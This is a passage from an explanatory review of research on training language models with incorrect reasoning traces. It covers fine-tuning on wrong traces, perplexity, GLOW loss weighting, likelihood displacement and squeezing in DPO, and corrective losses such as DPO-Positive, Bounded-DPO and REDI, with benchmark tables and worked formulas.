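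For the main experiments, Gemma-2-27B wrote 64 solutions to each training problem. A program sorted them by final answer, and the researchers randomly picked one right and one wrong trace per problem when possible. They then fine-tuned small base models on the right traces, the wrong traces or the human-written solutions that came with the problems.

The benchmarks were MATH, GSM8K, MBPP (short Python programming tasks) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. An MBPP program counted as wrong if it ran but failed at least one test. Countdown has no human-written solutions. The table gives the highest accuracy each model reached during training, in per cent.

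| Test | Student | Human-written | Wrong traces | Right traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
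| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16 | 36 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21 | 38 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18 | 34 |

Training on wrong traces worked better than training on human-written solutions in seven of the nine comparisons. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-1.5B on the two mathematics sets, where the model was already strong and no training data helped much.

However, the human-written solutions are a weak baseline. With four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH and Llama-3.1-8B scored 19%, the same as after training on human solutions. Training on wrong traces could also beat training on human-written solutions without beating training on right traces. Someone who has sampled 64 solutions to a problem usually has some right ones, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

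Right traces usually do better there. They score higher for all three students on both MBPP and Countdown, and on Countdown they roughly double the score. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong traces and 22.3% with right ones over five runs with different random seeds, so that ordering doesn't depend on a single run. Llama's one-point advantage for wrong traces on MATH is less convincing because it comes from taking each model's best score on the test set, which favours erratic runs. Averaged over all of training, Llama scored 18% with right traces, 17% with human solutions and 15% with wrong traces.

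The strongest evidence for imitating wrong traces comes from GSM8K, where training on them beat training on right ones by one or two points, a gap small enough to be chance on 1,319 test problems. The two sets of traces also came from different problems. The teacher produced a wrong answer for only 594 training problems, so the wrong traces all came from problems it found hard, while the right traces came from a random 594.

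Countdown probably shows the opposite result because a wrong attempt contains so little worth copying. In one example, the task is to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. The right trace computes 86 − 50 = 36, 36 + 63 = 99 and 99 − 42 = 57. The wrong one computes 86 − 42 = 44, then uses 63 − 6 = 57 without having made a 6, and ends with an expression equal to 31. Some of its arithmetic is correct, but the puzzle tests the ability to find the right combination, and the trace contains no example of that. Training on wrong traces still raised scores 5 to 10 points above the untrained models' scores with four worked examples, perhaps by teaching the rules and the form of an attempt.

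### Closeness to the model's own distribution

Wrong traces beat correct human solutions, so something other than correctness must matter. Chandra and colleagues argue that it is distance from the student's own distribution, meaning how probable the student finds the text before training. They estimate this from the loss at the start of training, and from perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

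$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model gives the tokens a geometric mean probability of one quarter. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, the starting loss was 0.86 on human solutions, 0.57 on correct traces and 0.58 on incorrect ones. Human writers skip steps, vary their notation and use phrasing to which the student model assigns low probability. Setlur and colleagues had used the same idea to explain why models learned more from their own correct traces than from those of stronger models.

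The paraphrase test is meant to isolate this factor. Gemma-2-27B paraphrased each human solution under instructions to keep the same logical steps and answer. After training on the paraphrased solutions, Gemma-2-2B scored 20% on MATH, up from 17% with the originals. Gemma-2-9B rose from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% when trained on the teacher's own correct traces and 32% on its incorrect ones. On MBPP, paraphrasing added 5 to 18 points.

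This is the best evidence for closeness, since the mathematics stayed the same. But the rewriting reduced perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, which raises the average token probability from 25.0% to 25.8%. So small a shift is unlikely to account for the whole gain. The one paraphrase that Chandra and colleagues print also explains the area formula more fully than the original and ends with the standard line announcing the final answer, which the original lacks. Clearer steps and a consistent ending could help a model whose test score depends on a program finding its answer.

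In their results, Gemma-2-2B did worse when trained on its own wrong traces than on the teacher's. It reached 15% on MATH with its own wrong traces, compared with 19% with the teacher's and 17% with human solutions. No text is closer to a model than its own, so closeness alone doesn't explain these scores. A 2-billion-parameter model's failures presumably contain fewer valid steps than those of a 27-billion-parameter model.

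Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found another limit. For about 500,000 mathematics problems, they collected traces with correct answers from two strong open models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. Four student models fitted the DeepSeek traces far more easily, with training loss settling at 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for the gpt-oss traces. Yet all four did better after training on the gpt-oss traces. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, averaged 50.5% on five mathematics tests after training on the gpt-oss traces and 29.5% after training on the DeepSeek traces. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the DeepSeek traces often jumping to a new idea without following up the last one, a habit the students learned. They measured loss during training, whereas Chandra and colleagues mostly measured it at the start,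 but the result still casts doubt on choosing training data by how easily a model fits it.

The idea is better supported as one factor among several. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct traces from either the larger Qwen3-14B or a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had already been through reinforcement learning. Traces from the reinforcement-learned version gave better results outside mathematics. A mix of 70% traces from that version and 30% from Qwen3-14B did better still.

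### Mixing in fully flawed traces

Chandra and colleagues also tested how different amounts of bad reasoning in the training data affect a student model. They told Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed solutions to the MATH problems, with invented formulas at every step. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade need 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons need. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3. The researchers mixed such traces with correct ones in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

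| Training data | Accuracy on MATH | Compared with human-written | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | 0.17 | – | 0.86 |
| Right traces | 0.23 | +0.06 | 0.57 |
| Wrong traces | 0.19 | +0.02 | 0.58 |
| 25% fully flawed | 0.18 | +0.01 | 0.55 |
| 50% fully flawed | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.59 |
| 75% fully flawed | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| 100% fully flawed | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.59 |

They conclude that models tolerate moderate error, because the mixture with 25% flawed traces still performs as well as human-written data. But compared with fully correct traces, the same mixture loses 5 of 23 points, and no further 25% increase in flawed traces lowers the score by more. The apparent tolerance therefore comes mainly from the choice of baseline. Other groups have corrupted traces in more varied ways, and their results depend heavily on the type of error.

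The last column matters more for the argument about closeness. Every synthetic set starts at nearly the same loss, including the one made up entirely of invented formulas, yet accuracy ranges from 23% down to 8%, so closeness can't make up for bad reasoning. The untrained model scores 12% without examples, and training it only on flawed traces made it worse. Ordinary wrong traces do about as well as the mixture with a quarter flawed, which fits the idea that most of their content is usable.

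### Wrong mathematics traces and other subjects

Tian and colleagues compared training on wrong traces with training on right ones. They used Qwen3-8B, a model that generates long reasoning before answering, to produce traces for problems from OpenMathReasoning, a large mathematics collection, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. They dropped traces longer than 8,192 tokens and kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones, about 7,200 in all for mathematics and 17,400 for MMLU. They then trained five student models for 20 passes on right traces, wrong traces or both.

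The table shows the students trained on mathematics. The mathematics score is an average of four tests, and the general score is an average of MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and BBH, a mixed reasoning test.

| Student | Maths: right | Maths: wrong | Maths: both | General: untrained | General: right | General: wrong | General: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 36.3 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
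| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.7 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 22.2 | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

In mathematics, students trained on wrong traces scored about the same as those trained on right ones. On the general tests, every student scored higher when trained on wrong traces, by 12 points on average. On two further tests, of planning and medical knowledge, training on wrong traces gave scores 4 points higher.

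Training on MMLU traces produced a weaker version of the same pattern. Four of the five students did better on the general tests with right traces, but wrong traces were better on mathematics by an average of 2 points. That average depends on a competition set with only 40 problems, where a 10-point lead means four more correct answers. The advantage also disappeared for the two largest students.

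### The entropy explanation and GLOW

Tian and colleagues attribute the advantage to the variety of wrong traces. They argue that right traces follow a few successful templates, which a model soon memorises, whereas wrong traces fail in many different ways. This variety prevents the model from relying on shortcuts, and its training loss falls more slowly. After training, it keeps more options open while it reasons. They measure this with the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged separately over the deliberation and the final answer. On problems outside mathematics, average entropy during deliberation was 0.67 for the model trained on right traces and 0.92 for the model trained on wrong traces. In the final answer, the two were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.78. The model trained on wrong traces also wrote "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often, and had higher pass@k outside its training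 subject for every $k$ tested from 4 to 32.

These measurements show that the models behave differently, but they don't show that errors in the traces caused the difference. Qwen3-8B probably writes more hesitant text on problems it gets wrong, and a student trained to imitate that text will write hesitantly too. Correct traces on equally hard problems might have had the same effect.

Their training method, Gain-based Loss Weighting (GLOW), uses right and wrong traces together and gives more weight to those the model is slow to learn. If $\ell_i^{(t)}$ is the loss on trace $i$ in pass $t$ through the data, its gain and its weight are

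$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \ell_i^{(t-1)} - \ell_i^{(t)}, \qquad w_i^{(t)} = \alpha\big(1 - \sigma(\beta \Delta_i^{(t)})\big),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants and every weight is 1 in the first pass. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 12$. A trace whose loss drops from 0.80 to 0.60 gets a weight of 0.08, while one that drops only to 0.78 gets 0.44, more than five times as much.

The reasoning is that, for a small update with learning rate $\eta$ in direction $G$, the gain is approximately $\eta\,\langle \nabla \ell_i, G\rangle$. A small gain can mean that the trace's gradient points away from $G$, so extra weight on the trace adds something new. It can also mean that the model has already learned the trace, but then the gradient is small and the extra weight has little effect.

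GLOW raised the five student models' average from 50.1 to 52.5 in mathematics and from 65.2 to 66.3 on the general tests, compared with ordinary training on both correct and wrong mathematics traces. It also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. After the same GRPO training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.5% on MMLU with GLOW and 72.8% without it. GLOW's weighting formula does not use the answer label. Early in training, up to 80% of the traces it weighted most heavily were wrong, but that share then drifted towards half. The gains are therefore evidence that traces that are slow to learn are useful, whether or not their answers are wrong.

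### Do the errors cause the advantage?

The first doubt comes from the results for both kinds of trace together. On the general tests, wrong traces alone averaged 65.3 over the five students, both kinds together 65.2, and right traces alone 53.4. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 66.2, 65.6 and 51.4. Right traces evidently did no harm outside mathematics when combined with wrong ones. The set of right traces seems instead to have lacked something that the other two sets had, not necessarily errors.

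A second doubt is whether the "wrong" traces were actually wrong. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign an error type to each one, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics traces (71%) under "Evaluation System". Their appendix on error types doesn't define this one, but the classification prompt lists two subtypes: "Incorrect Ground Truth", where the answer key is wrong, and "Correct Answer Parsing Error", where the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer. In either case, the trace's answer may have been right and its reasoning quite possibly sound. Gemini could also be mistaken, since a model that makes the same error as the trace will judge the key to be wrong. But if its classifications are even roughly correct, most of the "wrong" mathematics traces were good solutions that had been mislabelled, and only 1,061 contained an error of their own.

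That would undercut the argument from varied failures, and it fits the difference between the two data sets. In the MMLU set, Gemini attributed only 23% of the traces marked wrong to evaluation errors, so a much larger share were truly wrong, and the benefit in other subjects shrank to 2 points or less.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled repeat. It drew right and wrong traces from the same 3,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B, with its long deliberation switched off, attempted each problem 16 times, giving 22,222 right traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Across four students and two training losses, models trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of models trained on right ones. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the two groups differed by about a point on average and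 neither was consistently better, so the large advantage outside mathematics did not reappear.

Three of these groups trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on MMLU-Pro, so their scores can be set side by side:

| Study | Untrained | Right traces only | Wrong traces only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 26.6 | 32.7 | 53.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | 38.2 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| Hou and colleagues, traces from Qwen3-14B | 9.2 | 1.1 | – |

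The same untrained model scored between 9% and 38%, which can only reflect how each group asked the questions and read the answers. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a score of 1.1% is far worse than guessing and suggests that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most of the responses. Training on mathematics can apparently change how a model presents its answers enough to ruin its score on a multiple-choice test. This might explain the weak results that Tian and colleagues got from right traces, though nobody has tested the explanation. A checker that rejects correct answers in unusual forms leaves a very uniform set of "right" traces and puts the more varied ones in the "wrong" set.

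Training on right mathematics traces can also improve performance in other subjects. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 long mathematics traces, all with correct answers. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 61.8% to 74.4%, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 44.1% to 63.3%. Scores outside mathematics often fell early in training before they recovered, so a short run can make right traces look worse than they are. Short training doesn't explain the result of Tian and colleagues, who trained their models for 20 passes.

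### When copying wrong traces is worthwhile

The finding that wrong traces can be nearly as good as right ones still holds. Yu and colleagues think this is because imitation mainly teaches a model to break a problem down and work through it at length, rather than any particular fact. They also trained two larger student models only on problems the models could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The models improved about as much as they did with a random selection of problems, although they had few new answers to learn.

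They also tested whether models trained on wrong traces had memorised the mistakes, by giving them the same problems again. A model that had memorised them should do badly. Qwen3-4B-Base instead improved from 13.1% to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% it reached after training on correct traces.

Yu and colleagues caution that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct, with a late slip in arithmetic or a miscounted index, because a competent model wrote them. Their result is therefore weak evidence about traces that are confused throughout, such as the bakery trace, and the lemonade experiment suggests that those do real harm. The students had at most 14 billion parameters, and much larger ones could copy errors more faithfully.

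Wrong traces seem most useful when right ones are scarce. Trained on only 512 right traces, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on five mathematics tests. Adding five wrong traces for each right one raised this to 26.4%, and the benefit shrank as the number of right traces grew. When Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 wrong traces to 39,000 right ones, Qwen2.5-7B's scores on general reasoning tests rose to the level of a model trained by reinforcement learning. In both cases, the wrong traces also made the training set much larger. Hou and colleagues found that larger sets cover more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, so some of the gain may come from quantity alone.

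## The case that wrong traces damage training

Training against wrong traces works as intended only if it makes them less likely without also making right traces less likely, and critics doubt that it does. A right and a wrong solution to the same problem share much of their text, and the same parameters produce both. An update that makes the wrong solution less likely can therefore make the right one less likely too. This effect is called likelihood displacement, and a developer who watches only the training loss won't notice it. In mathematics, the lost probability is likely to go to other wrong answers, because they far outnumber right ones. On this view, a developer with enough right traces should discard the wrong ones.

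Several groups have measured the drop in probability that critics describe. Whether it lowers accuracy depends on which outputs become more likely instead, and fairly small changes to the loss function have made wrong traces useful on mathematics tests.

### A loss that constrains only a difference

DPO's loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has brought the log-ratio of the clean bakery trace to −5 and that of the slip trace to −15. Then

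$$\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)] = 0.1 \times (-5 + 15) = 1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(1) \approx 0.313.$$

The loss has more than halved from its starting value of 0.693. Yet the clean trace is now about 148 times less likely than under the reference model, and the slip trace about 3.3 million times less likely. If each had started with a probability of 0.2, their combined probability would now be about 0.0013, and the rest would be on traces outside the pair, such as the muddled one.

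Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the DPO loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever non-zero probability the chosen response has. The pull toward zero also gets stronger as the rejected response's probability shrinks, because the derivative of the loss with respect to it includes a factor of one over that probability, which grows without limit.

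However, a figure like 148 can exaggerate the change in a long trace. Over 1,000 tokens, a log-ratio of −5 averages −0.005 per token, which makes each token only half a per cent less likely. A model could lose that much probability at every token and still write the same solution under greedy decoding. The loss matters more when it falls on a few decisive tokens, such as the 48 in the clean trace.

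### Why the chosen trace falls

DPO pushes the chosen trace up, so it may seem odd that the trace can become less likely. The reason is that both traces depend on the same parameters. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to those parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_c - g_r$, which changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

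$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c) \propto \|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_r) \propto \langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2 .$$

The gap between the two traces' log-probabilities grows by $\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss improves. But the chosen trace becomes less likely whenever $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. For example, with $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $g_r = (2, 1)$, the chosen trace's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected trace's by 2 − 5 = −3, so both fall while the gap widens by 2.

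In 2024, Razin and colleagues showed that this can happen in a very simple setting. They asked three small models to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. After briefly training the models to imitate the preferred tokens, they trained each one with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

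| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |

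The size of the fall in probability is a poor guide to the harm. In the fourth row, "Yes" lost almost all its probability under Llama-3-8B, but much of that probability went to the same word with different capitalization or spacing. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

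In their explanation, the network condenses the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and stores another vector for every token. A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden embedding and that token's vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative a token is and one for how common it is as a short reply, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the hidden embedding moves in the direction (−1, 1). The inner product of this direction is 0 with "No", −2 with "Never" and 2 with "Yes", so the logit of "Yes" rises the most. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which by itself can only raise the chosen token's probability. That probability falls when the movement of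 the hidden embedding outweighs this effect.

### Similar pairs and the CHES score

For whole responses, the theory adds a term that depends on how similar the hidden embeddings of the two responses are. Razin and colleagues simplify this term into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_c$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every token of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one, then

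$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \|H_c\|^2 .$$

The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall. With $H_c = (3, 1)$ and $H_r = (5, 1)$, the score is 16 − 10 = 6, but with $H_r = (1, 2)$ it is 5 − 10 = −5. The exact theory gives each pair of tokens its own coefficient between −2 and 2. The score sets every coefficient to 1 because the measured coefficients were mostly positive.

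To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two general chat data sets and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On the main data set, the chosen responses always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and they became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response that was longer than the chosen one, because almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive and a longer response adds more of them. A long wrong trace paired with a short right one might therefore score high even if they share little wording. To filter data, they use a version of the score that corrects for length.

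The study's best-known result concerns safety. For each prompt in a set of unsafe requests, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model being trained and labelled a refusal as better than compliance. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the model refuse more often, but it lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and probability shifted to compliance. When the researchers trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, the refusal rate rose.

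A right and a wrong trace for the same problem always reach different answers, unlike two refusals, but they may otherwise be almost identical. The clean and slip traces from the bakery problem both begin with 4 × 12, then subtract 30. The refusal result is therefore a reason for caution about near misses, but not direct evidence about mathematics.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different account, in which the main danger is a rejected response that the model already finds improbable. Lowering the log-probability of a token $s$ changes the logits in proportion to

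$$\Delta z_s \propto -(1 - p_s), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto +\,p_v .$$

Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.60, the correct token 0.25, a third token 0.14 and the rejected token 0.01. One large training step against the rejected token, which adds 0.60, 0.25 and 0.14 to the first three logits and subtracts 0.99 from the fourth, changes the probabilities to about 0.69, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.002. The rejected token loses less than 0.01, but the correct token loses about 0.05 and the most likely token gains about 0.09. If the rejected token had been the one at 0.60, the same kind of step would have raised the probabilities of all three others. Ren and Sutherland call this shift of probability towards the most likely token the squeezing effect.

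The formula also shows why the danger is greater in DPO than in the negative-only training that Zhu and colleagues analysed. Their formula multiplies every change by the sampled token's probability, so an improbable token has little effect. DPO works on log-probabilities, which removes that factor, and its rejected responses often come from another model.

Ren and Sutherland tracked the effect in chat models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and paraphrases of both became less likely. To see where the probability went, they summed the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position in the chosen responses. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The most likely token need not belong to a good answer, and they suggest the effect may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

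Their remedy is to train the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected response before running DPO, so that the rejected response is no longer improbable when DPO penalizes it. Before DPO, a ChatGPT judge slightly preferred the ordinary model, but after four passes of DPO it preferred the model with the extra imitation training 69% of the time.

The two explanations conflict over whether squeezing can make the chosen response less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed mathematically, where responses are single tokens and the hidden embedding is fixed. DPO raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's, and the effects on all other logits cancel. The resulting changes are +1 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for the rest, so the chosen token can become less likely only if the hidden embedding changes.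 In the example above, with the embedding fixed, the correct token's probability would rise from 0.25 to 0.48.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated when DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down across many tokens, and they consider the two analyses compatible. The cancellation requires both tokens to follow the same text, which is true only where the two traces first diverge. After that point, the penalty acts on continuations of the wrong trace and affects the right one through shared parameters. Squeezing may therefore describe where much of the probability goes, while similarity better explains why the chosen response loses it.

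Later papers give different accounts. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon and attributes it to directions in which the loss curves sharply. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes squeezing from a general fall in the likelihood of both responses, and adds a third pattern in which the likelihood of already unlikely responses falls disproportionately more.

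Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), argues that a model's own responses are safer negatives because the model assigns them fairly high probability. Yet the models whose refusal rates fell were trained on their own responses. Using a model's own traces may well reduce squeezing, but it does not prevent the harm from pairs that are too similar.

### Why displacement costs more in mathematics

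Many replies to a chat request are acceptable, so if the chosen one loses probability, another good one may gain it. A mathematics problem usually has only one right answer, so Razin and colleagues conclude that almost any such displacement in mathematics is catastrophic. This is how they explain earlier reports that DPO lowered scores on reasoning tests.

That conclusion goes too far, because many correct traces can lead to the same right answer. The clean bakery solution could begin "48 rolls came out of the oven" and be just as good. If probability moves from one correct wording to another, the chosen trace becomes less likely but accuracy doesn't change. Displacement lowers accuracy when the correct traces as a group lose probability, and the log-probability of a single chosen trace isn't enough to determine whether that has happened.

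### Adding a reward for the right trace

The simplest remedy is to keep the preference loss and add imitation of the chosen trace. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|},$$

where $|y_c|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen trace and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the added term. They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model that is now several generations old, and paired right ones with wrong ones. After training on 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, they sampled new solutions from the updated model and repeated the process.

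The first round includes a direct test of the added term, since ordinary DPO used the same pairs. All scores are percentages on GSM8K.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| Imitation of the chosen traces | 65.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 61.8 |
| Ordinary DPO after imitation of the chosen traces | 60.3 |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1 |

These results can be used to support both sides of the debate. Ordinary DPO did worse than imitating only the chosen traces, and it lowered the score of a model that had already imitated them. With the added term, training on the same wrong traces scored almost eight points higher than imitation, and three more rounds took accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. The log-probability of the chosen traces fell under ordinary DPO and rose with the added term. Imitation alone was also flawed, because it raised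 the log-probability of the wrong traces almost as much as that of the right ones.

Cho and colleagues object that the added term outweighs the preference loss. They calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the values Pang and colleagues used, it contributes at least ten times as much as DPO to the gradient on the chosen response. But their formula omits the division of the added term by response length. For a trace of 200 tokens, the added term has a weight of 1/200 = 0.005, while DPO's weight starts at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, and the two are about equal at a margin of 3. The added term therefore matters most once a pair is well separated, when pushing the wrong trace down further brings little benefit.

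DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form that Cho and colleagues give, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)] - \lambda \beta \max\big(0, -\rho(y_c)\big)\Big).$$

With log-ratios of −5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the value inside the brackets is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the penalty raises the loss from 0.313 to 1.70. But a model can still reduce the loss by suppressing the rejected response alone. If the rejected log-ratio falls to −50 while the chosen one stays at −5, the loss drops to 0.13. Cho and colleagues criticise the method for this reason.

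Their own alternative, Bounded-DPO, limits how far suppressing the rejected response can reduce the loss. In the loss term for the rejected response, it replaces the model's probability with a mixture of the model's and the reference model's. If the two are weighted equally, the mixture can never fall below half the reference probability, so suppressing the rejected response soon stops reducing the loss. They prove for a single pair that, with this weighting, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step.

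### Reinforcement Distillation

Pang and colleagues used traces from the model they were training. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, instead trained a small student on a teacher's right and wrong traces, using a method called Reinforcement Distillation (REDI). According to the squeezing account, this case should be worse.

The data come from an open collection of mathematics solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. A rule-based program and a Llama model acting as judge had each checked every answer. Xu and colleagues count a trace as right only if both checkers accept it, and as wrong if either rejects it. This keeps bad answers out of the right set, but it labels a correct solution wrong whenever either checker fails to recognise it. The resulting dataset has about 78,000 right traces and 53,000 pairs, each with a right and a wrong trace for the same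 problem.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is first trained to imitate the right traces, then trained for one pass on the pairs. For the second stage, the group began with ordinary DPO and found a trade-off between peak accuracy and stability. When the initial update sizes were similar, $\beta = 0.001$ gave a peak accuracy of 80.9% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, but training then collapsed, with accuracy and the probabilities of both traces dropping sharply. Runs with $\beta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$ stayed stable but peaked at 80.3% and 78.3%. Tuning the learning rate raised the peaks to 82.3% for $\beta = 0.001$ and 81.2% for $\beta = 0.01$.

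This led them to ask what remains of the loss as $\beta$ approaches zero. In DPO, the weight on each pair contains the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. As $\beta$ shrinks, this factor approaches one half for every pair, so pairs that the model already orders well keep their full influence. A similar limit for SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides log-probabilities by length, gives a very simple loss. REDI reduces the weight of its negative term:

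$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}} = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{|y_r|}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the training is plain imitation, and with $\alpha = 1$ the two traces have equal weight. At a high learning rate, accuracy reached about 80.8% with $\alpha = 1$ before training collapsed, while with $\alpha = 0.8$ it reached a high level and stayed there. The peak was about 79.8% with $\alpha = 0.5$, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ the model barely improved on the first stage. These runs used the same pairs, so the comparison is good evidence that the wrong traces themselves contributed to the gain.

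All the methods in the table started from a model trained with three passes of imitation. The average covers four mathematics tests and OlympiadBench, which includes both mathematics and science.

| Second stage | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 18.1 | 41.9 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 24.6 | 47.2 |
| SimPO | 81.1 | 24.8 | 47.2 |
| Equal weights ($\alpha = 1$) | 81.7 | 25.8 | 47.7 |
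| REDI ($\alpha = 0.8$) | 81.7 | 27.3 | 48.3 |

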